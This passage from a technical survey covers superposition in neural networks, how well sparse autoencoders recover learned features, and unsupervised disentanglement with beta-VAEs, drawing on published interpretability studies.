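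But these guarantees cover the worst case, in which all the overlaps push a reading the same way. Usually they partly cancel. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d, so the interference from 100 active features is typically about √(100/d), or 0.09 in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions. A threshold of 0.5 would then misread roughly one feature in every 70 inputs, even with a million features to check. This estimate assumes that overlaps behave like random ones and that active features have strength 1. If both are roughly true, a layer can hold far more features than the guarantees cover.

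The direction a probe uses to read a feature can also differ from the feature's own direction. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe for "cat" can still be exact if it lies at right angles to "happy". Even so, the layer needs roughly k² dimensions. The table of every probe's response to every feature has rank at most d, but it must be close to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. Garg and colleagues show that if d is too small, some probe must respond to many other features with the same sign, and these errors add up.

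They also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU after the dot product does not lower the requirement. This step never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot separate inputs that a threshold could not. The result is compatible with the two-feature example, where ReLU helped a great deal, because that code failed when both features were active and the theorem applies only to codes that never fail.

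The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, only if the number of features active at once, k, stays fixed. If every feature is active with the same fixed probability, k increases as features are added. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to d, though the ratio of features to dimensions rises as features become sparser.

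### Computing with shared dimensions

Stored features are useful only if later layers can compute with them, which takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that has to compute m′ new features, each the AND of two stored ones, such as "mentions a dog" and "is in French". On the order of log m′ neurons can store the results if few features are active at once, but computing them takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons.

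The proof counts the bits needed to describe the task. Specifying a list of m′ ANDs takes about m′ log m′ bits, and the network's weights have to contain those bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so with a few bits per weight, n² must be at least of order m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, ignoring constants, computing the results takes about 4,500 neurons and storing them takes 20. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features, which is still far more than n. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit.

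The limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any such list when given the right weights, but a single fixed task can need less. Shi and colleagues describe a network by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are active. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons that receive both. The required width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs that factor alone is about 25 billion, so the construction is a theoretical result about very large numbers of inputs, not a practical design.

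Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by training a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately would take two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons between them and handled more features than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that toy problems of this kind involve largely trivial computation.

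In a later experiment, Braun and colleagues trained a network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the low loss. The network also passed its input directly to the output through a random embedding, which slightly mixed the features. This changed the task from computing ReLU(x) to computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small numbers. The network's advantage came from fitting Mx, and it disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M.

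Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. With squared error, the network again computed half the functions and left out the others. With the fourth power of the error, it spread its errors over all 100. The exponent matters because it affects whether leaving out one feature gives a lower loss than computing two imperfectly. Errors of 1 and 0 on two features give a total squared error of 1, while errors of 0.8 on both give 1.28. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so spreading the error gives the lower loss.

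In the resulting network, each feature used 5–7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10–12 features. Moving one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons made the second feature the strongest output in every pair tested. This is good evidence that the network computed with a shared code, although its outputs were on average about a fifth too small. Heimersheim worked on all three studies, so the dispute partly reflects researchers revising their own earlier interpretation. Language models train on a different loss from either of these, and nobody has shown which kind of solution that loss tends to produce.

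### Do large language models use superposition?

The last step of a language model uses one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Models with a few thousand dimensions commonly have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so these vectors can't all be orthogonal. If each token counts as a feature, the final layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

The middle layers are harder to judge because nobody has a list of their features. Adler and Shavit cite a study in which researchers extracted about twelve million interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which can split one feature into several, so their count is only a rough guide to the true number.

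Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for indirect evidence in how the loss falls as models grow. They trained a version of the toy network in which some features were more common than others, and controlled superposition with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With strong decay, the network represented only the most common features. Its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped, so the benefit of extra width depended on how quickly frequencies fell from common features to rare ones. When they instead pushed the vectors towards length 1, the network represented every feature, and its loss was inversely proportional to d for a wide range of frequencies. This is because the interference error is proportional to the squared cosine between two vectors, which averages 1/d for random directions.

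Liu and colleagues then examined language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as a power of 1/d, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

The agreement is suggestive but does not establish the mechanism. Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features and measure overlaps only at the output. The wider models in these families are also deeper, and they say they don't know how much of the loss comes from depth. Averaging many independent noisy parts can also make loss fall as 1/d, although they think this explanation mainly applies to models with more capacity than their task needs. A stronger test would change the amount of superposition in a language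 model of fixed width and check whether the loss changed as predicted.

Superposition might also explain some adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large false reading. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe another small experiment in which all 1,000 attacks failed once the layer had as many dimensions as classes. The evidence for ordinary deep networks is mixed, and adversarial examples also have good explanations that do not involve superposition.

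Language models very likely store more features than they have dimensions, because they handle so many rare subjects. It is unknown how much of the polysemanticity in their neurons comes from superposition. Shi and colleagues found no study that measured its contribution against those of other causes. The evidence that large models also compute in superposition is even weaker. Even a successful probe for "A and B" would not show this, since suitable random networks already make such combinations readable.

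### The width that one axis per concept would need

A layer that gives every feature its own axis needs as many units as features. Twelve million features would need twelve million units, nearly a thousand times GPT-3's width of 12,288. A full weight matrix between two such layers would have 144 trillion entries, compared with 151 million at GPT-3's width.

Most of those weights could be zero, and most of the units would be inactive on any given input. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a network ran computations only for active neurons, replacing a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones would add almost no computation. Superposition might then lose its advantage. Mixture-of-experts models already do a coarse version of this by running only a few blocks of neurons for each token. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect less superposition in these models, but Shi and colleagues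 found no direct test of this prediction.

Another option is to keep the ordinary width and represent fewer concepts. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, the 12,288 most common of twelve million features account for about 59% of all occurrences. The layer would miss the other 41%, and with them nearly all the features for obscure people and places.

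A designer could also represent all the concepts without giving each one its own axis. Assigning a random direction to each of a million named concepts takes no training, and by the estimate above, 12,288 dimensions would be enough to read them with few errors when about 100 are active. People would still specify which concepts the layer represents, though no single unit would have a meaning. Specifying how the concepts relate would be harder, because placing "dog" near "cat" increases the interference between them, and related concepts are often active together.

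## Can sparse autoencoders recover the learned features?

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to infer one from the language model's activations. They choose how many directions the SAE can use and roughly how many can be active at once. Training finds the directions, and people name them afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

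A researcher first runs a language model over a large body of text and records its representation h of each token at one layer. The SAE converts each h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The list z is called the code, each of its entries is a latent, and column j of W_dec is the direction dⱼ of latent j. Apart from the offset b_dec, the decoder computes z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, the same kind of weighted sum that the network is thought to use for its features. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than the layer has units.

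With so many directions available, there are countless ways to rebuild h. Training therefore minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where the second term, known as an L1 penalty, discourages activity in the code. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise shrink z for free by lengthening them. The penalty also removes most of the freedom to rotate, because rotating a sparse code generally makes it dense. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives the exact symmetries of an SAE as reordering the latents and rescaling them by positive amounts.

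The L1 penalty has the side effect of making active latents too small. If a latent has the right direction and its value should be 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to rebuild h from a small group of latents alone and from successively larger groups that contain it, which encourages the first group to represent general features.

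### From word vectors to Claude

Sparse codes of this kind predate large language models. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, rewrote GloVe's 300-coordinate vectors as codes with 3,000 coordinates, 91% of them zero. An optimisation routine found the code for each word separately, without an encoder or a lexicon. The average score on seven tests rose from 76.2 to 79.4. The sparse coordinates were also easier to interpret. The researchers showed people four words that scored highly on one coordinate and a fifth that did not, such as "identity" among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Across four sets of vectors, people spotted the intruder 57% of the time for the original coordinates and 71% for the sparse ones.

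In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied an SAE to a small transformer and published thousands of latents, many of which people could interpret. Work from that time found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at a high value, Claude talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that these experiments push a latent beyond the values it normally reaches, and often break the model. Such demonstrations show that a direction can influence the output, but not that the network ordinarily uses it as a unit.

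### Splitting and absorption

A sparse code can reconstruct h perfectly and still divide it differently from the network. Suppose the network has a direction a for "starts with the letter a" and an orthogonal direction c for "apple", so that "apple" is represented as a + c. A dictionary that keeps these two directions separate needs two latents for "apple", each with value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that contains the combined direction (a + c)/√2 needs only one latent, with value √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore pushes training toward the combined direction, and the latent for "starts with a" stays off for "apple". Researchers call this feature absorption. Training a TopK SAE also favors the combined direction, because it uses one of the k active latents instead of two.

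Feature splitting is a related problem, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. It suggests that the number of latents determines which features a researcher finds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that give each text a single embedding. As the dictionary grew, the accuracy of the best latent for "starts with a" first fell, as splitting would predict, then recovered at the largest sizes. Their larger SAEs also had a larger k, the number of latents that can be active for each text. When they gave the small SAEs the same k as the largest ones, the dip disappeared, so too tight a limit on active latents may cause much of the splitting.

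### Features that need more than one direction

The circle of weekdays, which Engels and colleagues described in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), does not fit an SAE's format. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent can be active. With N evenly spaced directions, the error can be as large as sin(π/N), so keeping it below 10% takes 32 directions and below 5% takes 63. If two latents can be active, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly. But the point midway between two of them requires both latents at full strength, which gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. Giving that point its own direction would reduce the penalty to λ, so training still has an incentive to add directions.

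*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves general versions of both points. If a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active, the number of directions must grow without limit as the permitted error shrinks. The second result, which covers an L1 penalty but not TopK, is that extra directions lower the loss even when the dictionary already spans the feature's subspace.

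As a remedy, they also propose replacing single directions with small groups that switch on together. In the language model Mistral-7B, they selected the latents and groups that responded to the names of months. Twelve of the 77 ordinary latents accounted for 28% of the selected latents' activity, while two of the eight groups accounted for 67%. One group arranged the months in a ring in calendar order. Moving the representation around the model's own ring changed which months the model predicted, so the model uses that ring in its predictions. The groups also reduced absorption in GPT-2, but they reconstructed its representations less accurately.

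An ordinary SAE could assign one latent to each of the seven days of the week and reconstruct all seven representations exactly. The latents' labels would look sensible, but they would not show that the representations lie on a circle.

### Training again from a different random start

Retraining an SAE does not change the language model, so latents that correspond to the model's own features should reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same data from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52%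 of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The type of SAE made a large difference. The following all had about 60 active latents.

| Type | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
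| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructed the representations least accurately. Some instability remained even with more training, as the unstable share of TopK latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Removing a set of stable latents worsened GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their automatically written descriptions mentioned word fragments more than three times as often.

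Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different choices of axes within the same subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also fitted those of other runs well. A researcher might therefore be able to identify a subspace even when no single direction within it is reliable.

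However, this subspace is large. Its effective dimension was 59–65% of the layer's, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Agreement on a subspace this large is much less informative than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

### When is a dictionary unique?

Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network has a definite set of features to find, although splitting and instability might suggest otherwise. They assume that every representation is exactly a weighted sum of M feature directions, with at most K features active and no negative weights. The proof requires two conditions. First, the length of any weighted sum of up to 2K directions must be at least γ times the length of its weight vector, for some fixed γ above zero. Two different weight vectors with at most K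 active features each differ in at most 2K places, so this condition guarantees that they never produce the same representation. Second, every set of K features must be active together in some representations, with weights that vary freely.

Now suppose that a competing dictionary also rebuilds every representation exactly. The theorem shows that it must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, in any of three cases:

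- it has the same number of directions and the same limit K;
- it has a lower limit than K, whatever its size;
- it has fewer than M directions and a limit below 2K.

Using even one fewer direction therefore at least doubles the number of active features needed for some input. Peng and colleagues compare this to coining words. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could use one word for the pair, but would then need a second word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree alone.

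The apple example breaks the second condition, because "apple" never occurs without "starts with a". Peng and colleagues handle such hierarchies of parent and child features separately. The exact directions are no longer unique in this case, but a good enough dictionary still has latents that are active on the right inputs.

Real SAEs are also too small and only approximate, so the researchers prove a second result for dictionaries with m < M directions. With a suitable choice of K, such a dictionary recovers a feature, at least approximately, if the feature's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m most common. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers only about √m features, ignoring constants, or 362 for the largest SAE they trained. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly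 is for words, the guarantee covers almost none. Their simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

The theory predicts that SAEs will still find common features when their size or training data changes. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was typically 1% and never more than 15%.

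These results are good evidence for a shared core of frequent features. Rare features remain doubtful, and the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found were also the rarer ones. Both studies suggest that the features researchers find reliably are mostly those that appear often in the training text.

### What reconstruction scores miss

Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error of ĥ to the variance of h. The SAEs in the table above leave 11–17% of the variance unexplained. Researchers sometimes call this remainder dark matter, and it may contain noise, rare features, or structure that a short sum of directions cannot express. In many editing experiments, researchers change one latent, decode the edited code, and add the original error h − ĥ back before the language model continues. This restores what the SAE missed, so the model behaves normally apart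 from the edit. A successful edit therefore does not show that the dictionary is complete.

An SAE can also score highly without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial representations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. When frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real networks, each of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them very common.

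This test is demanding because 20 random directions are active in only 100 dimensions, so interference is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45. The same researchers allowed 160 active latents in one of their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and the same formula gives 0.26 for that case. But the artificial features occurred independently, which may have made the task easier. The experiment shows that the score can mislead, but its recovery rates need not apply to language models.

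Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with three versions whose learning was restricted. One kept its random directions fixed, and another kept its random encoder weights fixed. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B.

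| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact at a time | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

In the second test, one language model described what activated a latent, and another used the description to predict whether new texts would activate it. The last test might involve changing the country in which the model places Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. The first row is for JumpReLU and the others are for BatchTopK, and the number of active latents varies somewhat.

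The most damaging result is on concept detection, where the best of 73,728 random directions worked as well as the best of 73,728 learned ones. Success on that test may therefore only reflect how many latents there are to choose from. But fixed random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so training improved something these tests can measure.

The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's high scores show that these tests cannot distinguish roughly correct directions from accurate ones, but not that random directions are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues describe their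 results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar check by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but few latents reappeared between runs. Testing whether latents reappear therefore reveals a failure that isn't visible in the description scores.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

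Another way to judge an SAE is to test whether it helps with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained baseline probes directly on the representations in Gemma-2-9B, using logistic regression or one of four other standard methods. For the SAE probes, they used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

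Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so that trying many SAE versions would not inflate the results. They did this first with only the baselines and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding SAE probes also did not improve the average score with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

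An earlier Anthropic experiment had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used a latent's highest value over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text, through a small attention step, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

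*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering in Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Steering meant making a model write about a chosen topic. Simple statistical methods were best at detection. Asking the model in the prompt to include the topic was the most reliable way to steer it, and retraining the model came close. SAEs lagged on both tasks.

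Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that poor labels had hurt the SAEs' performance. In AxBench, a language model gives each steered text 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so points of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the final score 0. If a latent's label is wrong, steering with it will fail even if the latent works well.

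Jørgensen and Hansen used human-written tags to find better labels for latents. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", so they looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. For several forums, the scores were about equal to those of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices. Prompting still scored higher, and the new labels had improved its scores too.

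The reply shows that some latents steer well, but its test is easier than the original benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a matching latent, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no such latent. Their method also needs labelled examples, which someone could use to train a probe directly.

### Dictionaries built from chosen concepts

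People can build the dictionary themselves by choosing the concepts and using labelled examples to find the direction that the model learned for each one. For example, they can average the representations of all prompts containing "Mary" and subtract the average over all prompts to get a direction for "Mary". Replacing it with the direction for "John" should change the name that the model uses.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared SAEs with supervised dictionaries of this general kind in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Makelov's follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024), greatly improved on earlier results by using a simple rule to choose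 good SAEs. Edits made with TopK SAEs were nearly as good as those made with the supervised dictionary.

This comparison is the most favourable to SAEs, because they received no labels. It is also narrow, because the sentences follow a template and researchers already knew which properties mattered. When people know the concept they want, the supervised dictionary is simpler and, on this evidence, at least as good.

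An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has listed, which is the use that *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends. A supervised dictionary of black and white pieces would have missed the Othello model's distinction between its own pieces and its opponent's. Kantamneni and colleagues made a smaller discovery of this kind in a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical text but was also active on many sentences labelled grammatical, most of which turned out to be ungrammatical. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels.

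Logistic regression also exposed the errors once the researchers knew to look for them. But on the mislabelled sentences, a classifier based on the single latent was far more accurate than logistic regression, although the researchers had trained both on the original labels. The SAE had learned the latent's direction without any labels, which may explain the advantage.

### Do the latents match human concepts?

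Grindrod considers whether SAEs support a view of meaning in which "king" is a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Faruqui and Dyer's hand-made vectors have this form. If an SAE's latents were as easy to name, training would have produced something like their lexicon without anyone compiling it.

Some latents resemble entries in such a lexicon. In Peng and colleagues' largest SAE for Google's Gemini embeddings, the latent for food has a narrower latent for potatoes under it, which has one for hash browns under it. Smaller SAEs separate concepts less cleanly. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films, which the largest SAE represents separately. Accuracy on known hierarchies of cities, species and word beginnings was also highest in the two largest SAEs.

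*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested latents in SAEs for two Gemma-2 models without looking at any text. For each latent, Liu and Deng found the ten output tokens that its direction promotes most. A latent passed if these tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter passed, including one that promotes "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". In at least 88% of pairs, switching off a latent that passed changed the score of its main token more than switching off a comparable latent that failed.

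The figure of a quarter depends heavily on the test. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer, so half of that layer's latents automatically passed each part of the test. The spelling rule excludes a latent for a topic whose words are spelled very differently. A latent that fails may still represent a concept, or it may do something with no everyday name, such as directing attention from one token to another.

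Even a latent with a clear label may not match the concept that the label suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues found one labelled "mentions of living rooms" that detected the phrase in English almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.99, meaning that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99% of the time. On French translations of the same texts, its AUC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, and it was not active at all on the French phrase. The latent represented something closer to an English expression than to the single concept of a living room that people who speak both languages have.

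The label can also be wrong. Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but it was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone using an SAE in place of a hand-written lexicon would have to check its labels. Shi and colleagues note that even an accurate label does not show that the network uses the feature.

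## Can training give each factor its own axis without labels?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for separate features in a trained network. In disentanglement research, they try to produce such features during training, so that each coordinate represents one factor of variation, without labelling the factors.

Suppose a program draws images of a single shape, choosing its colour, size and position independently at random, and a network receives only the pixels. The network's representation is disentangled if each of these factors has its own coordinate or small group of coordinates. Changing the shape's size would then change only the coordinates for size.

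The best-known data set of this kind varies rotation instead of colour. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) created it for their paper *β-VAE*. They drew every combination of three shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations, which gives 737,280 images. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers specify it.

### A short and noisy code

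A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder, as an SAE does, but its code is short and noisy. For each latent j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The model then draws a random value from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the values drawn. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

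The sum measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from the standard one, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A latent that has the standard curve for every image adds nothing to the sum but carries no information about the image. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 is much more informative and adds 2.3. An ordinary VAE sets β to 1, and a β-VAE uses a larger value.

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a larger β would encourage disentanglement for two reasons. It limits how much information the code can carry, which should favour efficient codes, and it pushes the latents towards independent standard normal distributions. Independence cannot determine the axes, because independent standard normal variables remain independent after a rotation. The encoder adds noise to each latent separately, and this noise can sometimes determine the axes.

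For example, suppose the decoder needs the position to within 0.1 but the size only to within 0.5. If each latent has a total variance of 1, a latent with noise σ adds −ln σ to the penalty on average. Separate latents for position and size therefore give a penalty of 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, both latents affect the estimate of position, so both need noise as low as 0.1, and the penalty rises to 4.6. A larger β gives this difference more weight. But if both factors need the same precision, the penalty is the same for both codes, so it doesn't favor separate latents.

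To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues took pairs of images that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. They averaged the absolute difference in each latent over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from these averages. If one latent holds only size, it will barely differ between images of the same size.

| Representation | Score |
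|---|---|
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2% |

The β-VAE's score is impressive, but the classifier can combine several latents, so a high score does not guarantee that each latent encodes one factor. This may be why principal component analysis (PCA) beat the ordinary VAE by a wide margin, even though there is no particular reason to expect PCA to find the factors.

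Inspecting the latents gave more direct evidence. The β-VAE had one latent for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation. The two rotation latents resembled a sine and a cosine. Both repeated after a full turn for the heart, a half turn for the oval and a quarter turn for the square, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The program that drew the images treated rotation as a single factor with 40 values, but the images do not always contain enough information to recover the value.

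The right value of β depends on the data. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for these shapes, 5 for images of chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. The codes are entangled if β is too low or too high, and high values also blur the reconstructions. The researchers suggest choosing β using some labels, or by changing one latent at a time and looking at the resulting images. Both methods rely on a person who already knows what a sensible factor looks like.

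### Why the images cannot settle the axes

No method can find the right axes from the images alone. Suppose first that the true factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation R leaves it unchanged. If a program g draws the image g(z), a second program could start from the rotated factors z′ = Rz and draw g(R⁻¹z′). The two programs produce the same images equally often, so no number of images is enough to tell which set of factors is real.

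Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where the data are linear mixtures of hidden factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that it disappears for linear mixtures if the factors do not follow bell curves. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and at the diamond's left and right corners the second coordinate must be 0. The rotated coordinates are therefore not independent, so they cannot be the original factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the original factors by looking for independent coordinates, but it cannot determine their order, sign or scale.

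Images are not linear mixtures of size and position, however, and if the mixing can be nonlinear, the rotation can be hidden. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* with a construction that works for any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions:

1. Replace each factor's value with the share of values that lie below it, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
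2. Convert each share into the value at the same position on the standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

Here is the construction for two images, where size and position are uniform between 0 and 1 and the rotation is 45 degrees.

| | Size, position | On the bell curve | After rotation | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.90, 0.50 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
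| Image B | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.28, −1.28 | 1.81, 0 | 0.97, 0.50 |

The images differ only in position, but both new coordinates change. Over the whole data set, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, like the true ones. A decoder that begins by undoing the four steps would produce the same images, so someone who sees only the images cannot tell which coordinates are the true ones.

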